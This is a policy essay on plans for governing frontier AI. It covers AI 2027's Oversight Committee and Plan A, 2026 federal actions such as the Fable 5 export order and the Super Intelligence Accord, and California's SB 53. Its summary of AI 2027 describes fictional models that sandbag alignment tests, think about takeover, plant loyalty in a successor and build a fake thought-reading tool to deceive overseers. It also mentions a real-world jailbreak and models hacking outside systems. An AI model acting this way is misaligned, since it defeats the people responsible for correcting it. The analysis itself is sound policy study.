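Most of Anthropic's transparency requests can be met without Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring some disclosure, and Anthropic already publishes risk reports under its own policy. Companies can also invite outside evaluators voluntarily. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires it to do so in certain circumstances, and a state could require it by law. Anthropic says states and other countries could adapt the rest of the framework.

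Some of Anthropic's requests require federal action. States can't impose US export controls or give evaluators access to classified information about weapons. A rule that binds every American competitor nationwide also has to come from the federal government, because Anthropic can withhold its own dangerous model but not one from OpenAI or xAI, and a state's restrictions would not necessarily protect people elsewhere in the country.

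The lack of such a rule also affects what remains of Anthropic's promise to pause. If Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, it has promised to pause only when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the catastrophic risks. Mandatory evaluations could provide that evidence for American developers. Without them, Anthropic would have to rely mainly on what its competitors disclosed voluntarily or under state law. Even a federal law might not be enough, because the condition also covers any Chinese developer with a comparable model, which would be outside the American system.

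## AI 2027's Oversight Committee and the later Plan A

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a forecast rather than a proposal. It describes month by month how superintelligence might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. He and his colleagues wrote two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and recommended neither, although they thought slowing down was the better choice. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

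AI 2027 belongs among these plans because its better ending depends on a federal body, the Oversight Committee. People survive in the slowdown ending largely because the committee votes to slow AI development. In the race ending, the committee votes to continue and AI wipes out humanity.

### A contract instead of a law

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI to speed up its own AI research. By September 2027, it is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which make about a year of algorithmic progress every week. Its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind.

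The government gets involved through a contract in late 2026, when the Defense Department starts buying much more of OpenBrain's work on hacking, data analysis and research. About 50 officials from the White House and various agencies learn about the company's secret models, but most of Congress does not. In July 2027, other American developers ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but the president has already sided with the company.

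OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The model does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been trying to do them badly. Tools for reading its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its work gives it no reason to. This evidence is inconclusive. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Members of Congress issue subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause.

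In AI 2027, the White House worries about the model, job losses and the power of a private company. It amends its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management committee of company leaders and several government employees. Officials consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but back down when the company's employees protest.

In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they expect Congress and the courts to be too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the president to stop OpenBrain. *AI 2027* requires much less from Washington than ControlAI's licensing agency does, because the president can act without a new statute. But the committee has authority over only one company, and some of its members are the executives whose work it oversees.

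### Two votes of six to four

The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is weak and that a slowdown would give up the American lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests extra safety training and monitoring, which would let work continue at nearly full speed. The committee has no laboratory of its own, so it has to judge the model mainly from what OpenBrain's staff tell it.

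In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it rather than to the company. Agent-5 knows what evidence would make the committee stop the project and ensures that none appears. It builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which works in every test but wrongly reports that those thoughts are harmless. The committee gives Agent-5 more independence. China offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, but the president refuses because the United States is winning.

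In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. If the same ten people vote in both endings, only two of them have to vote differently.

OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it about five times as much expertise. They question isolated copies of the model about its past research and catch them contradicting one another. This persuades the company to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, still has the wrong goals, but it reasons in plain English, so it can't plot without its overseers noticing. It is also a much weaker researcher, speeding up progress on algorithms by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

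The change eliminates OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. To restore it, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five next-largest American developers and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent's stays at 10%.

This goes well beyond anything a president has done with the Act. It works in Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario mainly because the other companies agree. Their leaders don't sue, and they accept token payments for their computers in exchange for a place in the new organisation. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the takeover would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the leaders resisted.

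The committee's vote also delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028 in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain's researchers solve alignment in that time because AI does most of the work. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. They also think it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4 scheming, in which case the committee would have had no reason to vote on a slowdown.

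The committee's caution about Agent-4 does not extend to China. In February 2028 the president consults the committee and chooses to race for a decisive victory. The two countries agree to a treaty that summer, after their AI systems have secretly negotiated its real terms. The American AI tells the White House about those terms, but the Chinese AI deceives its own government.

### Who controls the committee

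After the takeover of the other developers, the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. At most 20 people then control the world's most powerful AI, and Kokotajlo and colleagues worry about what those people might do with it. In the scenario, some committee members fantasise about taking over the world.

A few executives or security staff could seize power by training the AI to obey them while it appeared to serve everyone else, then having it build the same secret loyalty into each new model. Alternatively, a president could openly claim command of military AI as commander-in-chief. In the past, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers to cooperate, but a ruler with an army of obedient robots would not.

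All members of the committee must approve any change to the rules that govern the AI's behaviour, and the committee's formal orders override those of individual leaders. Members can also read the records of one another's conversations with the AI, so none can secretly ask it for help plotting against the rest. These safeguards protect the members from one another but don't do much to protect the public from the committee as a whole.

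In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee could use a superhuman campaign adviser to help its preferred candidate in the 2028 presidential election. It gives both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because someone might expose any favoritism. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI instead. The vice president, who is also running, replies that Congress would be too slow. Most voters accept the vice president's argument, although they have no say in who sits on the committee.

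*AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee would eventually give up its power. If its members were divided, some might alert Congress or the press and force the others to share control. But members who had broken the law to gain power might fear that an honest superintelligence would expose them, and they would have a very capable AI adviser to help them stay in power. Federal involvement creates more danger in this plan than in the other four.

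### Plan A

In 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues promised to publish their own policy recommendations later. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, presents these as "Plan A". It is another scenario, this one describing what the group thinks should happen. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China reach a deal in about 2029 that delays it until 2040.

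Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Thomas Larsen, who worked on both scenarios, as wanting development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. Several companies in several countries would continue to build more capable AI, but slowly. The group hopes this would reduce the risks of losing control of AI, mass unemployment and a few people gaining too much power. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describe the deal as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. The countries would use the extra time to solve alignment, spread the benefits of AI and keep the process reversible.

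The deal depends on each country being able to see the other's chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write *AI 2027*, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that chips would have to be in audited data centres called "whitesites", and that auditors in chip factories would track new ones. The United States would see at least 98.5% of China's chips, and China would see almost all of America's. Neither country would have to trust the other, because each could detect any cheating large enough to matter.

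If China had ten million chips, it could hide the remaining 1.5%, or 150,000, which is enough for a large data centre. But the visible data centres would have about 66 times as much computing power. *AI 2027* discusses the same problem and concludes that small secret projects couldn't keep up with large monitored ones, because AI research needs so much computing power for experiments. A complete halt would remove this protection, since a hidden cluster would have no larger legal project to compete with.

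Plan A lets countries keep building data centres, whereas MIRI's draft agreement would cap training at a low level. Under Plan A, most progress would come from more computing power, while governments would try to hold back improvements in algorithms, partly because inspectors can detect new data centres much more easily than new algorithms.

Plan A also differs from MIRI's plan on secrecy. MIRI would restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable, while Plan A would require companies to publish their research ideas. Outside scientists could then check developers' safety claims. Openness would also address some of the worries about the Oversight Committee, which controlled a technology outsiders knew little about.

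The United States could regulate its own developers first and then invite China to adopt matching rules. This would be easier to start, and American officials could test their inspection methods at home before asking a rival to accept them. It works best for rules that barely slow development, such as chip registration and outside audits. A strict limit on development would be harder for the United States to maintain alone, since Chinese companies might catch up before their government agreed.

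### Objections to Plan A

Several critics think the plan focuses too much on data centres. In a LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. Tracking 98.5% of the chips would then be of little use. Another replied that about 90% of progress on algorithms depends on already having a lot of computing power, so small laboratories are unlikely to make such a discovery. Defenders pointed out that Plan A does try to slow research on algorithms. Nobody in the exchange could show that a much more efficient algorithm is impossible, and the plan includes no good response if someone finds one.

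The first reader also objected to open research, believing that AI has advanced mainly because scientists shared their discoveries, as Google's researchers did in 2017 when they published the design behind today's language models. The reader wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge, and wanted Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. A defender of the plan replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and check companies' safety claims.

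A third participant noticed a further problem with secrecy. If only the American and Chinese governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could use it to run a superintelligence without the other finding out. Publication wouldn't remove that danger, and it would give everyone else the algorithm too. Open research seems sensible for safety methods and ordinary improvements, but a discovery that made the chip controls useless would be a good reason for an exception.

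Other critics would delay superintelligence for longer. *AI 2040* includes a shorter scenario called Plan S, which aims for a delay of more than 25 years. One supporter of a longer delay hoped people could use the time to enhance human intelligence and then make wiser decisions about AI. One of the plan's authors said that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A", but doubted that enhancement could reach most of the population within 30 years. According to another participant, the authors expect any slowdown treaty to fall apart eventually, so they want to use the time it provides for alignment research. If they are right, a treaty designed to last 25 years might collapse before the work was finished.

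Someone who had spent months helping to produce *AI 2040* suggested a different compromise. Governments would sharply restrict the supply of computing power but let research on algorithms continue, which might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Restricting computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on research, but it would leave less legal computing power to outcompete any hidden chips.

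In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers the many people who complained that chip tracking would create a surveillance state. He recalls a story about a Washington insider frustrated that people in Silicon Valley insisted only a world dictatorship could enforce regulations the insider considered obvious. The comparison with ordinary regulation is fair for large data centres, because governments already inspect factories and power stations without watching everyone who uses their products. It would become less convincing if ordinary computers could run dangerous AI.

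The political objections are harder to answer. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises the plan for imagining that an alarmed president could quickly compel AI companies, reorganise their data centres and commit the country to a decade of inspections. Private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls spending, and judges decide disputes over property and constitutional rights. *AI 2027* could largely avoid these obstacles because its emergency lasted only months and the companies cooperated. A ten-year deal would have to survive lawsuits and at least two more presidential elections. Friedman also thinks the plan overlooks how AI could give China's ruling party even more power at home.

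A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that much of *AI 2040* may be too strange to persuade policymakers. Rodriguez and Cox name Vice President Vance among the millions who read *AI 2027*, so policymakers have shown some interest in the group's work. But interest in a frightening scenario doesn't mean they would agree to let Chinese auditors into American data centres.

### If no president acts

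The Oversight Committee can't exist without the executive branch. OpenBrain could appoint outsiders to its own safety board, which might even vote to stop using Agent-4. The technical work that follows wouldn't need the government either, since a company can invite outside researchers or build a model that reasons in plain English whenever it wants.

The committee could not take over OpenBrain's competitors, however. Without the president's help, OpenBrain would still have only 20% of the world's AI computing power after switching to a weaker model, and the American developers just behind it could overtake it with a model as dangerous as Agent-4. The race might be even closer than *AI 2027* assumes. In a later AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind. In that case, a committee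 that controlled only OpenBrain could slow it down for a month and achieve very little.

The slowdown ending therefore fails this test, but a willing government doesn't guarantee success. In the race ending, the same president and committee have the same evidence, but the committee makes the wrong decision, which leads to extinction.

Plan A depends less on the current government's attitude, because it relies on a future president being willing to act. The winner of the 2028 election takes office in January 2029, so the government's refusal to regulate in 2025 or 2026 doesn't disprove a plan for a deal in about 2029. The plan would be in trouble if superintelligence arrived earlier than Plan A predicts, or if the next president also refused.

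If no president agrees, the main part of Plan A fails. Chinese auditors couldn't inspect American data centres, and China would have no reason to open its own. In *AI 2027*, American companies own about 70% of the world's AI computing power by August 2027. If their actual share is close to that, a deal among the other countries would leave most of the important chips untracked. Other governments could still prepare for inspections, as they could under MIRI's agreement. American companies could also publish their research without waiting for a law, but the first to do so would give its methods to competitors that had promised nothing in return.

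## Has Washington been unwilling to regulate frontier developers?

Plan A doesn't need federal action until a new president takes office in 2029, but the other plans needed it sooner. Donald Trump's administration spent 2025 removing the few federal duties that applied to frontier developers. Then in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, something no US government was known to have done to an AI company before.

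### The case against regulation in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled many of Biden's other policies. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made American dominance in AI a federal policy. Officials had to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The duty to report large training runs and computing clusters ended, and no federal duty replaced it.

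In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and of the most powerful models. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

The next month Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The institute's work changed little. It still tested models by agreement with their developers, mainly for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons.

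The AI Action Plan followed in July and called for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists export controls, protection of intellectual property and national security screening as the plan's main tools against foreign adversaries. The government would monitor exports but leave American developers mostly unregulated, and it also tried to stop states from regulating them.

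The administration had a serious argument against regulation. Whichever country leads in AI may gain a large military and economic advantage, and an American licensing agency would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Even MIRI thinks a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months. Early rules also tend to become outdated, as o1 had shown within a year of Biden's order. AI had not yet caused a catastrophe, whereas the burden of regulation would have been immediate. President Trump was still making this case in June 2026, when he wrote that the United States leads partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)).

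These are better reasons to reject a halt than to reject testing. A developer can train its next model while officials examine the last one, so it loses some sales during a month's review but very little of its technical lead. Reporting a training run sets it back even less. Concern about China explains why the administration wouldn't adopt a plan like ControlAI's, but it doesn't really explain why officials no longer wanted to know who was training the largest models.

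### Executive Order 14409

The administration began to change course in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. By May the White House had drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days to review such models.

On 21 May President Trump postponed the order because he thought it might hold back innovation. David Sacks, who had been the president's AI adviser until March, reportedly helped persuade him. Sacks dropped his opposition when officials cut the review period to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The president signed the revised order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

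The order sets up a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of power grids and hospitals. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

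A developer can decline any of this. The order also says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A president who wanted to keep licensing possible would be unlikely to include that sentence.

The test improves on Biden's compute threshold by measuring what a model can do, so it could catch a model like o1. But it measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a virus, or one that deceived its developers as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, would qualify only if it was also good at hacking. The benchmark is also classified, so most outside scientists can't check whether it works.

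The order doesn't mention CAISI, which ControlAI had hoped Congress would turn into a regulator. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge, and only requires them to consult CAISI's parent agency, NIST. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, doubts that they can do the job. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed to cut another $700 million from its budget. A political purge had removed the NSA's leaders the previous year, and the Treasury knows about bank security but has little expertise in AI.

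*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated the order as a major change, while the Congressional Research Service thought it broadly continued the existing approach of voluntary testing and cooperation with industry. The administration had come to see some American models as a security problem, but it had not changed what developers were required to do. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, which is less surprising given that compliance was voluntary.

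The order also didn't specify what would happen if officials still thought a model was dangerous after 30 days and the developer wanted to release it anyway. The Brennan Center noted that the developer could apparently go ahead, although it might face legal and financial retaliation. The administration took much stronger action against a developer ten days after the president signed the order, before the testing process was ready.

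### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strict safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

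The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would have to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed online.

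The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it was hard to exclude only foreigners because many people use a model through other software, without logging in to the model itself. If a German engineer at a company in Ohio used a coding tool that passed some of her questions to Fable 5, her access could count as an export to Germany under export law, even though she never left Ohio. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of everyone using every such tool.

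The letter didn't give specifics about the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards so that the model would help find software vulnerabilities. The company called the problem narrow and said other developers' models had similar weaknesses. Another company had apparently warned the government that foreign adversaries could exploit the jailbreak, according to the Brennan Center. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* noted that the role of an alleged link to China was still unclear when the episode ended. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the government overreacted.

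The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis either. According to Just Security, Commerce most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to send an "is informed" letter, the kind it had sent to Nvidia in 2022. The later letter lifting the restrictions supports this, because it uses the language of export licences. But such letters usually concern particular buyers of chips or chip-making equipment who might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. This order covered every foreigner, and officials seem to have been worried about hacking. A court might not have accepted that use of the Act, but the order ended after 18 days, so the legal theory remains largely untested.

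Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that the model had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. AI researchers instead use the word to describe whether a model pursues the goals people intend.

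In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, address them and cooperate with the government, according to DW. In its own account of the release, Anthropic described new safeguards, more government testing before release, and more information sharing. It was also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that the company would provide technical staff to help government evaluators.

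The Next Web thought these conditions looked like what Anthropic had to accept to bring Fable 5 back online. One of them was early access for government testers, which Executive Order 14409 had made voluntary at the start of the month. Anthropic already supported such testing, so it may have agreed to much of this willingly, but it was also losing business to competitors every day that Fable 5 stayed offline.

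### Government requests after June

OpenAI soon limited a release too, at the government's request but without an order. On 26 June, the day Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5 to some users, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners instead of making the general release it had planned. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

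In early August the administration finished, but didn't publish, the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 required. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still secret. Voters and most of Congress didn't know what the government wanted from developers, though the developers may have.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events together amount to licensing and that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The government decides which standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it, and companies know what happened to Anthropic.

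This is a fair description of June and July, but it is less certain that a stable system followed. The evidence is one order, one request and a document that outsiders could not read. On 17 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, was still calling for mandatory reviews because testing remained voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that he thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

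### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September developers had disclosed several cases of AI models hacking into outside computer systems, and calls for regulation were growing. The White House responded with another voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI.

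Each company promised four layers of checks:

- Internal controls would monitor its models during training and use, especially for abilities related to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. The controls should also prevent the models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team would check that those controls worked and fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls.
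- An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from the teams and the auditor and make sure the company acted on them.

The Accord resembles parts of what Anthropic had asked Congress for in June, but without the government agency. No official can fine a company for ignoring its auditor or stop it from releasing a model. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or specify how to test a model. It says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". President Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*).

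The Accord is more specific about company management than the commitments the Biden White House obtained in 2023, and the leaders of the main American developers signed it. If a company publicly promises independent audits and doesn't carry them out, the Federal Trade Commission might also sue it for deceiving its customers. But the promise would have to be clearly broken, and a company could keep it by using a lenient auditor.

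Self-policing also creates a legal problem that regulation would mostly avoid. The companies promised to meet regularly and agree on safety standards, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. If Congress set the standards, companies wouldn't have to agree on them among themselves.

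On the day he signed the Accord, the president also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, so federal documents that use the new term may be about ordinary AI systems such as chatbots.

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others, and has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It has not announced any binding rules,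 but it could eventually recommend them, since one of Clayton's tasks is to plan responses to "SI-enabled threats".

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will coordinate AI-related investigations and prosecutions, mainly to protect American technology and punish people who misuse it. The founding memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, also directs the group to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

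On 3 December officials met the Accord's signatories to set dates. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. Still, the dates make the promises easier to check, because journalists and members of Congress can ask why a company has no auditor by January.

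### Does case-by-case control count as regulation?

The June order shows that the federal government has been willing to restrict a frontier developer at least once. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released the models, without waiting for Congress, and Anthropic complied the same day. LawAI had considered such an action possible in theory, and it happened under an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone.

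The episode also suggests that officials can change their minds quickly when they see a specific danger. MIRI and Aguirre both expected political will to come from a crisis or a near miss, and Mythos Preview's hacking ability was enough to produce some. A president with different aims could use the same methods. Aguirre's Appendix B opens with a White House request to pause large training runs. That request looked easy to refuse in March 2025, but after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI accepted a similar request to limit a release. Stopping a training run would hurt a company far more than a twelve-day delay, so it might resist, but it would have to consider what the government could do next.

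But the plans needed the government to control different things. ControlAI wanted a regulator to approve large training runs before they started. The June order came after Anthropic had trained and released its model. It denied foreign employees access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but as Anthropic described it, the order didn't stop American employees from using them to build a successor. Export controls restrict who can receive a technology, so they are a poor way to stop an American company from developing superintelligence in its own data centre with American staff.

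The administration wasn't trying to stop companies from building more capable AI. Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, President Trump issued a national security memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI. According to Mondaq, it told agencies to adopt the best models quickly and to make sure that no company could disable or change a system soldiers depend on without the government's approval. The Fable 5 order kept a powerful model from foreigners, and the June executive order was meant to help American defenders use such models before attackers did. Both policies are compatible with building more capable AI as fast as possible, so an official could support them and still oppose every limit in MIRI's draft.

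The June order didn't create a general rule either. Commerce didn't publish a standard that other developers could follow, and Anthropic said competitors' models had the same weakness. A licence requirement that applies to one company for 18 days can't assure competitors that everyone will take the same precautions. That assurance was one of the main things Anthropic wanted from federal law. Such a requirement would also fail against a developer that had already published its model's weights.

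*AI 2027*'s Oversight Committee is the closest match, because there too the president acts against one company without a new statute. The real episode makes that part of the forecast more believable. But the committee could decide whether OpenBrain used Agent-4 internally, whereas the letter sent on a Friday afternoon was a much cruder tool that gave the government no such power over Anthropic.

Critics of the June order also object to how much it left to a few officials. Just Security noted that private directives keep industry and the public uninformed about the threat. It asked Commerce to explain the danger, the steps that would resolve it and whether other models faced similar restrictions. It argued that without broader safety rules, the department might have no option except to send more secret letters.

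The Center for American Progress is more worried about abuse. It imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one, or delaying a company's model to help a competitor. It presents no evidence that either has happened. But Anthropic had reason to wonder whether it was being treated fairly. In February the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the Fable 5 order, according to the Brennan Center, and the jailbreak could have justified an order against any company.

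These objections matter for safety as well as for civil liberties. A voluntary system depends on developers telling the government about dangerous abilities. Anthropic had been unusually open about what Mythos Preview could do, and two months later it became the only company whose models the government took offline. If developers conclude that they will be punished for disclosing such abilities, they will probably disclose less. They may also put more effort into pleasing the president's advisers. The Brennan Center notes that some developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions.

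The Brennan Center and the Center for American Progress criticize the administration, but both want the federal government to oversee developers. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The Brennan Center wants testing standards written into law and notes that only Congress could create and fund an independent body to test models and perhaps license them. These proposals are closer to the federal regulation that the transition plans relied on than what the administration provided.

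Acting case by case can be reasonably defended, because models change faster than legislation and an official who finds a serious weakness can't wait a year for a new rule. Even a good licensing law would need such an emergency power. But in June 2026 Commerce had the emergency power with almost no ordinary rules alongside it. Emergency powers work best with ordinary rules, because the rules settle most cases in advance and give a court something to compare the emergency action with.

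So through December 2026, the plans were wrong to assume the kind of federal regulation they needed. The administration wouldn't impose general rules on how companies build frontier models, but it was willing to override an individual company when it saw a threat to national security, and it found that this worked. Planners can therefore count on federal power more safely than before, but they have little reason to expect the government to use it to slow development.

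### The four federal acts in December 2026

The closest thing to licensing lasted 18 days and didn't cover training. Testing expanded but remained voluntary. Compute reporting had moved backwards since 2024, even though a president could order it without Congress. The administration did keep working on foreign access to chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November Commerce issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. Such a rule may give officials some information about who uses American chips abroad, but it gives them none about what OpenAI or xAI is training in the US.

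| Federal act | What existed in December 2026 | What the plans still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | No general requirement. Commerce had restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models from 12 to 30 June, and Executive Order 14409 disclaimed any licensing power. | Permission before training, published standards and coverage of every frontier developer |
| Mandatory evaluation | None. Developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to models with strong hacking abilities, and six companies had promised to hire outside auditors. | A legal duty to test, common methods and a power to act on the results |
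| Compute reporting | No federal duty to report large training runs or domestic computing clusters since January 2025. Export controls covered some foreign sales and use of chips. | A register of large training runs and clusters in the United States |
| Treaty leadership | A dialogue with China about AI, but no American proposal for binding limits | A draft treaty, a way to verify it and a domestic law to enforce it |

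## Can state and European law stand in for federal law?

Congress had passed no safety law for frontier developers by December 2026, but three states and the European Union had. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Together with the EU's AI Act, these state laws require much of the disclosure that Anthropic asked Congress to mandate in 2025. None of the four laws lets an official refuse permission for a training run.

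### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. Newsom presented the new law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Biden's order, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.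 This applies only if the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. These summaries matter because a developer's most capable model may be kept inside the company for months before the public hears of it, as Agent-4 is in *AI 2027*.

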